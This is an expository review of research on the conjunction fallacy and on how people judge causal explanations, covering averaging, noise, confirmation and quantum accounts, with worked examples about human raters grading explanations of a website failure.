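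Asking how many women fit a description leaves less room for interpretation than asking for a probability. When 20 other students explained "frequency", all but one of their 55 explanations were about numbers. In another experiment, when students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, 13% made the error. When students were instead told that Linda had been picked at random from those 200 women and were asked for probabilities, 67% made the error. Both versions describe a definite group, so having a group in mind cannot by itself explain the lower error rate.

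Such questions help partly because they ask for estimates instead of rankings. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite three earlier studies with 460 participants in which people made the error about 30 percentage points less often when they estimated probabilities than when they ranked them.

In reply, other researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity while keeping the question about probability. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of the field, describes three such attempts:

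- To stop people reading "bank teller" as excluding feminists, researchers added a bank teller who is not a feminist as a separate option.
- To avoid the word "probable", researchers asked people to bet real money on future events.
- To settle the meaning of "and", the terms of a bet stated that both events had to happen for the participant to win.

Error rates often fell, but most participants still made the error. The review concludes that the original error rates were somewhat inflated, but that the fallacy can affect more than half of judgments even with careful wording. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, attribute much of the apparent fallacy to the ambiguity of "and". But in the 2021 replication of the joint experiment by Mellers and colleagues, a less ambiguous "and" did not lower estimates for Linda.

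Hertwig and Gigerenzer also have an answer to the bet on dice, which used neither the word "and" nor "probability". Participants might have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens, regardless of order. The longer option would then be the right choice, because the probability of four reds and two greens in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for four reds and one green in five rolls. However, this reading is rather strained because the instructions referred to a sequence appearing on successive rolls.

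Raters asked which explanation of the website failure is "more likely to be correct" might take that to mean "more convincing". They would then be answering a different question from the one intended, and clearer wording should remove much of their preference for the detailed explanation. Asking them to judge "believability" would not help. In a 1990 experiment that Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite, people ranked the statements about Linda almost identically whether the instructions said "probable" or "believable".

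### Averaging the parts

People may also combine probabilities by the wrong rule. Probability theory requires them to multiply, but they may take something closer to an average. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version in which the less probable claim counts for more:

estimate for A and B = β × P(A) + (1 − β) × P(B)

Here A is the less probable claim, and β is its weight, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose someone gives Linda a 0.1 chance of being a bank teller and a 0.8 chance of being a feminist. If β is 0.7, their estimate that she is both is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. This is about three times their estimate that she is a bank teller, even though she cannot be more likely to be both than to be a bank teller.

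Nilsson and colleagues tested the idea with 29 students in Basel and five boxes of marbles. Each box held solid and striped marbles in proportions that the students had to learn by watching 40 draws. The students then estimated the chance of single draws, such as a solid marble from the red box, and of combinations, such as that draw together with a striped marble from the blue box. Afterwards they repeated the whole procedure. The instructions explained what a probability was, and more accurate answers improved the students' chance of a bonus.

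On average, the estimates for single draws were only 0.03 to 0.04 too high, but those for combinations were 0.17 to 0.18 too high. About half of the estimates for combinations broke the conjunction rule. Further practice helped the students order the combinations correctly, and the correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62, but they overestimated as much as before. Averaging would produce this pattern because it gives likely combinations higher estimates than unlikely ones but makes nearly all the estimates too high. The averaging formula predicted most students' answers better than multiplication did.

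These results are also awkward for accounts based on stories or wording, because marbles fit no stereotype and the instructions defined "probability". But averaging cannot explain what happened when Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford students about a runner named Peter. His best time for the mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. The students ranked several outcomes of his next race, including these:

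- He runs the second half-mile in under 1:55.
- He runs the mile in under 4:00.
- He does both.

Of the students, 76% ranked the combination of a very fast second half and a mile under four minutes above at least one of its parts, and 48% ranked it above both. Averaging can't explain the 48%, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers being averaged. A very fast second half would make a mile under four minutes much more likely, and the students seem to have responded to that connection. Nobody ranked a mile under 4:00 above a mile under 4:06, so they didn't ignore the conjunction rule altogether.

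If people average, random variation in their estimates could still make the combination sometimes rank above both of its parts. But if all three estimates had the same mean and varied independently by the same amount, the combination would come first only a third of the time. Tversky and Kahneman accept that averaging may cause some errors, particularly when people receive the probabilities as numbers.

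In other cases, averaging predicts too many errors. Costello and Watts point out that, even with random variation, the averaging model implies an error rate of at least 50% for every pair of claims. In some experiments, the observed rate was 10% or less when both claims were improbable.

If raters average probabilities, padding an answer with a likely fact would make them trust it more. Suppose an answer gives a doubtful cause for the website failure, with a probability of 0.3, and adds the time of the failure, which the rater is 95% sure is right. With the same weights, the estimate for the whole answer is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.495. The added time raises the estimate from 0.3, even though it is not evidence for the cause. A doubtful addition would lower the estimate. In the earlier example, the claim that Tuesday's update caused the database shortage has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 =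 0.3. Averaging it with the 0.6 for the shortage gives 0.39, well below 0.6, so the rater would still prefer the short answer.

### Noise in memory

Costello and Watts argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random slips. In their model, someone estimating how many men have had a heart attack calls to mind a sample of men and counts those who have. With a small probability d, the person misclassifies a man, in either direction. If the true share is p, the expected estimate has two parts. The men who have had heart attacks and whom the person counts correctly contribute (1 − d)p, and the healthy men whom the person counts by mistake contribute d(1 − p). Together these make:

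expected estimate = (1 − 2d)p + d

Counting errors pull estimates towards the middle of the scale, because when an event is rare, many more people could be included by mistake than missed.

Suppose 10% of men have had a heart attack, 30% are over 55, and 7% fall into both groups. With d at 0.05, the expected estimate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.14 for heart attacks and 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.113 for the combination. Individual estimates vary around these figures, so some people will put the combination higher. But the combination's average estimate is lower, so no more than half of people should make the error. The model in this form therefore cannot explain the Linda problem, where most people do.

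Costello and Watts therefore added a second assumption, that people slip more often on combinations because checking whether a man meets two conditions takes two decisions. If the slip rate for combinations is 0.09, the expected estimate for the combination becomes 0.82 × 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.147. This is above 0.14, so more than half of people should make the error.

The same calculation accounts for Mr. G. If the age belongs to an unrelated man, the probability of both claims is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, and the expected estimate is 0.82 × 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.115. That is below 0.14, so fewer than half of people should make the error. On this account, the causal link matters because it makes the combination more common, whether or not people find the story satisfying.

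The slip rates in this example best fitted data from two experiments in which 45 people each looked at sets of coloured shapes. As the model requires, people's estimates for combinations such as "red square" varied more than their estimates for single features. They were also less accurate, with a typical error of 0.08 compared with 0.03 for single features. In ten further scenarios, including Linda, a simulation came within about four percentage points of the observed error rates on average. The simulation used those observed rates as an input when searching for a suitable probability for each combination, which makes the close fit less impressive.

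In a related model, the Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, people also judge from small mental samples, then move their estimates towards the middle to allow for the sample's size. This correction is reasonable, because someone who imagines five cases and finds no match should not conclude that the probability is zero.

If slips cause the fallacy, people who give inconsistent estimates should make more errors. Nilsson and colleagues tested this by asking the students to estimate each combination of marbles twice. The correlation between inconsistency and errors was almost zero in the first round and 0.08 in the second. This counts against the model, but with fewer than 30 students, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

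For the two explanations of the website failure, the model predicts that raters will overrate the detailed answer but won't commit the fallacy in their average ratings. With the same slip rates, the short answer's 0.6 becomes 0.59 and the detailed answer's 0.18 becomes 0.24. The model predicts the fallacy mainly when the short answer is unlikely and the added claim is almost certain to be true if the short answer is. Collecting more ratings would even out the variation between raters, but the detailed answer's average would still be 0.24 instead of 0.18.

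### Support mistaken for probability

Evidence supports, or confirms, a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. One simple measure of support is the size of the increase:

support = P(hypothesis given the evidence) − P(hypothesis)

Evidence can strongly support a hypothesis and still leave it improbable. Suppose 2% of people give music lessons, but 30% of people with a degree in violin do. Learning that someone has the degree raises the probability that they give lessons by 28 percentage points, yet most violin graduates still don't. A hypothesis can also be probable without any support from the evidence. Someone may be 90% likely to own an umbrella with or without the degree, so the degree gives that hypothesis no support.

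Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, argue that people commit the fallacy because they respond to this kind of support. In four experiments, they separated it from probability. The review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes one problem about a person, O., who has a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three statements:

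- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most people judged that the degree supported the music lessons more than the umbrella, but that the umbrella was more probable. Of those who wrongly chose a combination, 83% picked the one with the music lessons and 17% the one with the umbrella. In a second problem, about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person could ski and 21% that the person had a driving licence, although most people thought the licence was more likely. These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, so they do not measure how common errors were overall.

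Averaging predicts the opposite, because the more probable addition should produce the higher average. The noise model does too, because adding an umbrella barely lowers the probability of the statement, so a random error can more easily reverse the order. Costello and Watts say their model is consistent with the study's evidence about causal links, but it is hard to see how it would explain the umbrella result.

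People may rely on support because they are good at judging it. In a 2016 study that the review describes, researchers collected personal facts from 200 students at University College London (UCL), such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. Other UCL students then judged how likely a male or female student was to have each characteristic, and how strongly knowing the student's sex supported it. Their judgments of support were more accurate than their judgments of probability, and more consistent when they repeated the task 7 to 10 days later. The support judgments also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments. In daily life, strong support and high probability usually go together, so using support to estimate probability often works.

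The account can also explain why people sometimes rank a combination above both of its parts. The review reports that researchers gave 82 experienced internists the case of a man with long-term anaemia but red blood cells of normal size. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, usually makes the cells smaller, while alcoholism usually makes them larger. The normal size therefore counts against either condition alone, but if the man had both, their effects could cancel out. Of the internists, 49% ranked the combination above each condition alone, a ranking that averaging could not produce.

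There is also evidence against the account. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) reports three experiments on an earlier version of it, in which people did not tend to commit the fallacy on some problems that met all of that version's conditions for it. Crupi and Tentori replied that the experiments, properly interpreted, do not undermine their view. The facts about countries create a further difficulty, because knowing that France is larger than Costa Rica gives little or no support to an unrelated fact about two other countries. Confirmation may determine which additions are most tempting without causing every error.

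Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, think people judge how well a statement explains the facts. They imagine an egg that has hatched into a chick and expect most people to find "the egg was fertilised and a hen was brooding on it" more probable than "a hen was brooding on it". In their model, fertilisation matters only because hens are more likely to sit on fertilised eggs. Once we know that a hen sat on the egg, we learn nothing more about fertilisation from the hatching. The hatching therefore supports the longer statement no more than the shorter one, so the confirmation account predicts no fallacy.

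The example is weaker than it looks because unfertilised hens' eggs do not normally hatch, even if a hen sits on them. Hatching is therefore strong evidence of fertilisation even when we know that a hen sat on the egg. With a realistic model of eggs, the confirmation account might predict the fallacy after all. Trpin and Hartmann present the case only as an illustration and acknowledge that an experiment might need a different one.

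Their own measure asks how well a set of statements hangs together with the facts, compared with how well it would hang together if the facts had been otherwise:

explanatory power = (C₁ − C₀) / (C₁ + C₀)

C₁ is the coherence of the statements with what happened, and C₀ is their coherence with it not having happened. Coherence means how much the statements overlap in probability, relative to how much they would if they were unrelated. Trpin and Hartmann expect the fallacy whenever an added claim increases explanatory power. They apply this to the Linda and Peter the runner cases, using probabilities they consider plausible, and argue that it also covers the Mr. F. case, because being over 55 helps explain a heart attack. They ran no experiments, so their proposal has not yet been tested on a case that the confirmation account would get wrong.

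In the website example, both accounts suggest that irrelevant padding should do little to make an answer seem more probable. If raters respond to support, they will overrate details that match the evidence. An error message mentioning payments would make the claim about the payment service tempting to believe, even if most such messages are harmless. If raters respond to explanatory power, they will overrate details that make the failure less surprising, such as a faulty update that explains why it happened this week. Often the same detail will both match the evidence and make the failure less surprising. The review suggests comparing explanations that are equally probable but have different amounts of support, which would show whether support alone makes an explanation more convincing.

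### Quantum models

Some researchers use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe judgment, without claiming that the brain is a quantum system. In these models, answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person answers the next. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues present this approach as a coherent account of the conjunction fallacy and many other apparent errors.

A simple version represents the person's state of mind and each claim as directions on a page. The probability of accepting a claim is the square of the cosine of the angle between the person's state and that claim. Suppose that after reading about Linda, a person's state is 30 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", and that the two claims are 50 degrees apart. The probability of accepting "bank teller" directly is cos² 80°, or 0.03. The probability of accepting "feminist" first is cos² 30°,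 or 0.75. Accepting it moves the person's state to "feminist", which is closer to "bank teller", so the probability of then accepting "bank teller" is cos² 50°, or 0.41. The probability of accepting both in that order is 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.31, about ten times the probability of accepting "bank teller" directly.

These models can also explain why people's answers sometimes depend on the order of the questions. But the simple version cannot produce the results for Peter or the anaemia patient, because the probability of accepting two claims in sequence is never higher than that of accepting the first. Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argue that existing findings either contradict the quantum approach or give it only limited support.

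It is also doubtful that explaining the fallacy requires quantum mathematics. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that ordinary probability models can reproduce essentially any data from a sequence of decisions, as long as each decision can change the person's state of mind. These effects rule out only classical models in which answering a question leaves that state unchanged.

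The order of the claims could matter, because a rater might find a doubtful claim easier to accept just after accepting a familiar one than if the doubtful claim came first.

### What each account implies for remedies

No single account explains all the results. Causal fit and confirmation explain the Mr. F. and Peter results well, but explain little about the results for aliens or the sizes of countries. Averaging and noise can explain those cases, but not the violinist's umbrella. Ambiguous wording clearly adds to the error rate but does not explain all of it. More than one process probably causes the error, and the mixture may vary from problem to problem.

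The remedies in the table are inferred from each account's mechanism. The last column gives the most relevant laboratory evidence, none of which comes from people rating AI answers.

| Account | What should help | What should do little | Laboratory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with a picture or cause | Thinking about how many cases each statement covers | A reward for accuracy without a clearer view of the overlap | Counting men and estimating both parts cut errors from 65% to 11%; real money did not help with the dice |
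| Misread language | Defining "probable" and "and", or asking for counts | Asking which answer is more "believable" | Asking for counts greatly reduced errors; clearer wording about probability left many |
| Weighted averaging | Estimating each claim and letting software multiply the conditional probabilities | Clearer wording | Memory aids showing the separate probabilities reduced overestimation |
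| Random noise | Judging one claim at a time, with the evidence in view | Averaging more ratings of the whole answer | Estimates for combinations varied more and were less accurate |
| Confirmation or explanatory power | Asking how well the evidence fits, then separately how likely the answer is | Clearer wording | Rating Linda's typicality first cut errors from 88% to 59%, though Hertwig and Gigerenzer credit a change in how people read "probable" |
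| Quantum models | Considering the doubtful claim first | Defining "probable" while keeping the same order | Reversing the two claims within the combination made no significant difference in the health survey |

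## Experiments in which people rate explanations

In most of the experiments so far, people judged whether something was true or would happen. A rater who grades an explanation usually judges proposed causes of an event that has already happened. Researchers have asked people how probable such explanations are and how good or satisfying they are. The conjunction rule applies only to the ratings of probability. People preferred explanations with more causes in some experiments and explanations with fewer causes in others.

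### Two reasons for one decision

Leddo, Abelson and Gross extended the conjunction fallacy to explanations in 1984. *Heuristics Used in Reasoning with Multiple Causes and Effects* (Ahn and Nosek, 1998) describes one item from that study, about a student named John who decided to attend Dartmouth College. Participants rated the likelihood of several explanations, including that John wanted to go to a prestigious college, that Dartmouth offered a good course in his subject, and both reasons together.

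Participants rated two reasons together as more likely than one alone. Because the pair included the single reason and the question was about likelihood, these ratings broke the conjunction rule. But when the explanations were atypical, participants rated the pair as less likely than at least one of the two reasons.

The outcome being explained also seems to affect ratings. McClure, Lalljee and colleagues (1989), in *Conjunctive Explanations of Success and Failure*, note that in earlier research people rated combined causes as more probable for successes and completed actions than for failures. This may be because a success usually needs several things to go right, while a single fault can cause a failure. McClure and colleagues suspected that something else about the experiments might explain the difference.

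A second claim can also be a step in a causal chain instead of a separate reason. *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies* (2005) reports two experiments in which people rated explanations for facts that conflicted with their beliefs. Participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. By the same pattern, if a car unexpectedly fails to start, "someone left the lights on and the battery is flat" would seem more probable than "someone left the lights on". The flat battery shows how the lights could have stopped the car.

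### Explanations that share a mechanism

Ahn, Bailenson and Gordon (1994), in *Causal Attribution As Mechanism-Based Story Construction*, argued that a second cause helps only when people can combine it with the first into a single story of how the event happened. They tested this with 31 University of Michigan students, who rated explanations for six events, including a traffic accident.

For three of the events, the explanations described a mechanism, which is the process by which a cause produces its effect. For the other three, they gave only a statistical pattern. The students rated the probability of each cause alone and of both together, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high):

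| Type of explanation | One cause | Added cause | Average for one | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Kim is near-sighted and tends not to wear her glasses while driving | The road was very slick | 4.80 | 5.22 |
| Pattern | Kim is much more likely than other people to have accidents | Accidents were much more likely that night than on other nights | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Adding a second cause raised the ratings only when the explanations described mechanisms. One explanation in each pair contained the other, and the students judged the probability that each was "at least part of the actual explanation". They therefore had little reason to read the claim about Kim's eyesight as implying that the road was dry.

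For patterns, the students rated the pairs about as high as the average of their parts, so they probably still overrated the pairs. The equal ratings therefore do not show that the students followed the conjunction rule. Removing the mechanism stopped a second cause from raising ratings, but it did not make people treat that cause as another way the explanation could be wrong.

Another group of students rated one cause after learning that the other was true. With mechanisms, the average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.73. Once people knew that the road had been slick, they gave less weight to Kim's eyesight. With patterns, the rating barely changed, going from 4.08 to 4.17.

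If a slick road and poor eyesight each had a probability of 0.5 and were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. If learning of the slick road lowered the probability of poor eyesight to 0.4, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. People's doubt about a second cause should therefore make the pair less probable, yet students who judged the pair as a whole rated it above its parts.

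In a follow-up experiment, Ahn and colleagues kept the causes the same but used different words to suggest different stories. Participants had to explain why Charles left school, and the possible causes were that he was 21 and that the United Nations could not resolve a conflict in the Middle East. Briefly showing the word "DRAFT" beforehand increased the advantage of the two causes together, presumably because it suggested that Charles had gone to war. The word "GRADUATE", which fits only his age, made people more inclined to discount one cause when they knew the other was true. *Causal Attribution as a Search for Underlying Mechanisms* (Ahn and Bailenson, 1996) reports further experiments in which the size of both effects depended on how the two mechanisms were related.

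### Whether people reverse the question

A person rating explanations of Kim's accident should judge how likely it is that she had poor eyesight and the road was slick, given that she crashed. It is easier to judge how likely she was to crash, given both conditions. Two causes can make a crash more likely than one alone, so people who rate the pair higher may be answering the easier question correctly.

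Leddo and colleagues considered whether participants had reversed the question and rated how likely the reasons were to produce the event. They rejected this explanation because people who reversed the question would always rate two reasons above one, and their participants did not. Ahn and Nosek replied that two reasons that fit together badly can seem less likely to produce an event than one good reason, so the exceptions did not rule out a reversed question.

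Ahn and Nosek tested the idea with scenarios in which the same facts could be either causes or effects. In one version, distant parents and poor health both make a baby cry. In the other, the baby's crying makes her parents distant and damages her health. In their second experiment, 46 people answered questions on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the average results across eight such scenarios, using the lower-rated of the two single items:

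| Question | One item | Both items | Share rating both higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would these causes make the baby cry? | 4.8 | 6.2 | 96% |
| Did the baby cry because of these causes? | 4.8 | 6.4 | 92% |
| Would the crying have these effects? | 5.7 | 5.5 | 32% |

The higher rating for both causes in the top row is not an error, because the causes are given in the question. The ratings in the next row are almost the same, as we would expect if people treated the two questions as the same question. The question about effects already goes from cause to effect, so people don't need to reverse it, and most obeyed the conjunction rule.

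The word "because" may also have contributed. Someone who thinks neither cold parents nor poor health would be enough alone to make the baby cry might deny that she cried because of either one, but accept that she cried because of both. On that reading, the longer explanation doesn't imply the shorter one, so preferring it doesn't violate the conjunction rule. The question about effects doesn't have this ambiguity. Researchers who want the longer explanation to imply the shorter one should therefore ask whether the causes were present, or whether each played any part, instead of whether the event happened "because of" them.

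### When people prefer fewer causes

Other experiments have found that people prefer one cause to several. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) describes a 1993 study by Read and Marcus-Newhall about a woman who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the one that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. They did so whether they were asked how probable or how good the explanations were.

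The longer explanation does not include pregnancy, so the two explanations were not nested. The preference for pregnancy may also have been correct, because when participants estimated the probabilities of the three other causes separately, the product of those estimates was lower than their estimate for pregnancy.

Lombrozo invented diseases on an alien planet to separate simplicity from probability. Tritchet's syndrome always causes two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, then asked them for the "most satisfying explanation" of both symptoms in one alien.

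In one version, 50 of 750 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 610 had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. If the last two diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens (610 × 620 / 750) have both. Having both is then about ten times as common as having Tritchet's syndrome, but 39% of the students chose the syndrome.

In another experiment, 108 people saw individual aliens test positive or negative on a screen instead of reading the totals. The shares choosing the single disease were:

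| Probability of the two diseases, compared with the one | Totals on paper | Cases on screen |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifteenth as likely | 94% | 96% |
| Slightly more likely (10 to 9) | 89% | 59% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 61% | not tested |
| Twice as likely | 67% | 56% |
| Ten times as likely | 39% | 41% |

People took the numbers into account, but many needed strong evidence before they would accept two causes. Lombrozo calculated that the students who read the totals behaved as though the single disease was about four times as likely as the totals implied. When the two diseases together were twice as likely as the single disease, this would raise the single disease's odds from 1:2 to 4:2, or 67%, which matches the share of students who chose it.

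This result is hard to reconcile with the averaging account of the conjunction fallacy. When the two diseases together were 1.5 times as likely as Tritchet's syndrome, their separate probabilities were 0.33 and 0.29, while that of Tritchet's syndrome was 0.07. Anyone who averaged would have rated the pair at about 0.3 and chosen it. Most students chose Tritchet's syndrome, so if anything they were too reluctant to choose a combination.

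Lombrozo gave another group the same numbers but asked for the "most likely" explanation, and 46% chose the single disease, not reliably different from the 61% who had found it the most satisfying. She asked a further group for the most satisfying explanation, but also told them how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Only 17% chose the single disease. Stating the probability of the combination therefore reduced the preference for the single disease more than asking people to judge probability did.

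Choosing an explanation can also change how common people think its cause is. The people who watched the screen later estimated the frequency of each disease. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, those who had chosen the single disease thought that 19% of aliens had it, compared with 8% among those who had chosen the pair. The correct figure was about 7%. People overestimated the disease only when the evidence was against their choice, so Lombrozo argues that they did so because they had committed themselves to it.

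In *Causal Explanation*, Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe a study by Douven and Schupbach in which people watched ten balls being drawn from one of two urns with different mixtures of black and white balls. After each draw, they rated how well each urn explained the results and estimated the probability that the balls came from it. Their explanation ratings helped predict their probability estimates, even after the researchers accounted for the true probabilities.

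Adults do not always favour a single cause. In *Occam's Rattle*, Bonawitz and Lombrozo showed people a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter then pretended to tip a bag of chips towards the toy by accident, the light and fan both came on, and the participant had to say what had fallen in.

When a single blue chip was as likely an explanation as a red and a green chip together, 6 of 16 adults chose the blue chip, but only 1 of 16 did when the pair was six times as likely. Children aged about four to six also responded to the odds, though 5 of 16 still chose the blue chip at six to one against it. With a few coloured chips in view, adults could work out which explanation was more probable, so they did not need to rely on simplicity.

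### When people prefer more causes

Zemla and colleagues found the opposite preference in 2017, using explanations that people had written for one another on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum. They took three explanations for each of eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy. Each of 235 people read one explanation and rated how much they agreed that it was a "good explanation". The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* discusses the study.

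These explanations were not nested, and the main question was about quality. Explanations that named more independent causes received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.64. Longer explanations also received higher ratings (0.60), but length no longer predicted the ratings once the researchers controlled for the number of causes and how well written people found the text. The best predictor was how well the parts seemed to fit together (0.82). People also gave higher ratings to explanations they thought were true.

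Explanations taken from a forum differ in many ways, so the researchers also wrote nested ones. One of their six questions was why China's population was still growing despite the one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third combined the two.

Ninety people each rated one answer to each of six questions. The joined answers had a higher average rating than the shorter ones on all six questions, and 75 of the 90 people rated them higher on average. However, the joined answer had a statistically clear advantage over the better of the two shorter answers on only three questions.

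Participants in this experiment did not judge probability, so they did not commit the conjunction fallacy. But the results suggest how people can give an explanation credit for false claims. One explanation partly attributed China's population growth to a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Zemla and colleagues think people who are not asked whether a cause is real may assume it is.

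Ulrike Hahn, who wrote the Psychonomic Society's commentary, compares causes to arguments, since several arguments can make a stronger case than one. Adding a cause can also raise the probability that an explanation is right, if "right" means that at least one of its causes is real. If two proposed causes are independent and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the chance that both are right is 0.30, but the chance that at least one is right is 0.80. A rater who wants an answer to include a real cause should prefer the answer that gives both, even though it is less likely to be entirely correct.

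Detail can also make an explanation more specific without adding a cause. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer concrete explanations, although some philosophers argue that a good explanation should be abstract. An engineer might prefer "all 100 database connections were in use by 9:14" to "the database ran out of connections". These explanations are nested, because the specific version cannot be true unless the general one is.

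### Why the results differ

The wording of the question explains only part of the conflict. Ahn and colleagues asked about probability and found that people preferred two causes. In one experiment, Lombrozo also asked about probability, but nearly half of the participants chose a single cause that was less likely than the two causes together.

A more important difference is whether one cause is enough to produce the event. Tritchet's syndrome always produces both symptoms, so a second disease cannot make them more certain. Lombrozo's participants could have chosen the syndrome together with another disease, a nested alternative to the syndrome alone, but nobody seems to have done so on purpose in the experiments that gave disease frequencies. By contrast, poor eyesight does not guarantee a crash, nor do exemptions from the one-child policy guarantee a growing population. Zemla and colleagues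 suggest that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil combine the two preferences in what they call an opponent-heuristic account. On this account, people treat simplicity as a sign that the proposed causes are probable and complexity as a sign that they fit the evidence. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of the causes once the event is known, includes both considerations:

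P(causes given event) = P(causes) × P(event given causes) / P(event)

Suppose that 10% of drivers are near-sighted and don't wear their glasses, and that roads are slick on 30% of nights. Each of these drivers has a 1% chance of crashing on a dry night and a 5% chance on a slick one, or 2.2% on average. The top line of the formula is 0.10 × 0.022 = 0.0022 for poor eyesight alone, and 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0015 for poor eyesight and a slick road.

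Mentioning the slick road more than doubles the fit, from 2.2% to 5%, but poor eyesight and a slick road together are only 30% as common as poor eyesight alone. Better fit can fully make up for the lower probability of the causes only when the explanations are not nested. People who give too much weight to fit will commit the conjunction fallacy, while people who give too much weight to simplicity will make the error Lombrozo found.

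People may also prefer some longer explanations because they leave fewer causes unexplained. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe a doctor who attributes a patient's symptoms to pneumonia and a sarcoma, a type of cancer. Another doctor adds that the patient has HIV, which contributed to both. The longer diagnosis contains three causes but leaves only one, HIV, unexplained, while the shorter one leaves two. In experiments with similar structures, Pacer and Lombrozo found that people favoured explanations with fewer unexplained causes more than the probabilities justified. They found no evidence that the total number of causes mattered.

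A preference for "simple" explanations can therefore lead people to choose the longer of two nested answers. That preference still conflicts with Zemla and colleagues' finding that people gave higher ratings to explanations with more unexplained causes. Expectations about the subject may explain some of the difference. People expect a country's population growth to have many causes, but not a rash. Before reading the answers in the nested experiment, people said that a good answer should include several mechanisms, with averages between 3.8 and 5.7 on a seven-point scale.

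### When detail helps and when it hurts

In the website example, adding the claim about Tuesday's update should raise the short answer's rating. The update is part of the same mechanism as the database shortage, and it explains the shortage without leaving an additional cause unexplained. The results for Kim's accident suggest that the claim could also make the answer seem more probable.

Adding that the site's security certificate had also expired would be less likely to help. The certificate has nothing to do with the database, and a database shortage is enough to take the site down, so an engineer who accepted the shortage would probably discount the certificate as a cause.

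Details that imply something nobody has checked may also make an explanation less convincing. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva report that Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer asked people to compare two equally common diseases that could each explain a symptom. One disease would also have caused a second effect, which nobody had tested for. People preferred the disease that would cause only the known symptom and judged it more likely. Similarly, an answer claiming that the update had also damaged customers' orders might seem less believable until someone checked the orders.

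The alien experiments suggest that the extra detail would appeal less to the engineer if the engineer were shown that the whole answer has a probability of 0.18 and the short answer 0.6. Raters rarely have such figures, and if they are asked only how good an explanation is, they have little reason to rate it lower for including a detail that fits well but might be false.

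## When a less probable explanation is the better one

An engineer may have good reason to prefer the detailed explanation of the website failure, even knowing that its probability is 0.18 and the short one's is 0.6. The detailed explanation might save more time or explain more of what happened. Its detail might show that its author knows the system, or the answer might include evidence that the engineer can check. The first two reasons can justify preferring the detailed answer without making it more likely to be true, while the last two can change how likely it is.

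### What a true answer would be worth

A speaker who must be certain of everything can say very little. Tversky and Kahneman give the example "Inflation will continue so long as prices rise", which is bound to be true and tells the listener nothing. They suggest that an uncertain speaker might instead follow a "maxim of value" and choose the message with the highest expected value:

expected value = P(message is true) × value if true

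A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% can be better than a forecast of 3% to 12% because it is more informative, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, someone who sees an animal moving in the dark might sensibly call it a dog, since "beagle" would be rash and "animal" would be too cautious to be much use.

Suppose the short explanation of the website failure saves the engineer one hour if it is true. Its expected value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 hours. If the detailed explanation would save five hours, because the engineer could immediately reverse the right update, its expected value is 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 hours, so it is better. If it would save only two hours, its expected value is 0.36 hours, and the short explanation is better. The detailed explanation has to save more than about 3.3 times as much time when true, because it is about 3.3 times less likely to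 be true.

This calculation counts a false answer as worth zero, but a false detail can do harm. Tuesday's update did not cause 70 of every 100 such failures. If the engineer reverses it every time and wastes an hour in each of those 70 cases, the average value of the five-hour answer drops from 0.9 to 0.2 hours. But an engineer who can check each claim in a minute loses almost no time to the false ones and can still use the claim about the database when only that part is right.

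Tversky and Kahneman accept that someone asked "What do you think Linda is up to these days?" could reasonably prefer "feminist bank teller" to "bank teller". But they doubt that this explains the conjunction fallacy. They think people asked to rank statements by probability are unlikely to take this as a request to rank them by informational value. People also make the error in numerical estimates and in bets, where they have no listener to help. They grant that a preference for informative statements could make the conjunction rule harder to see.

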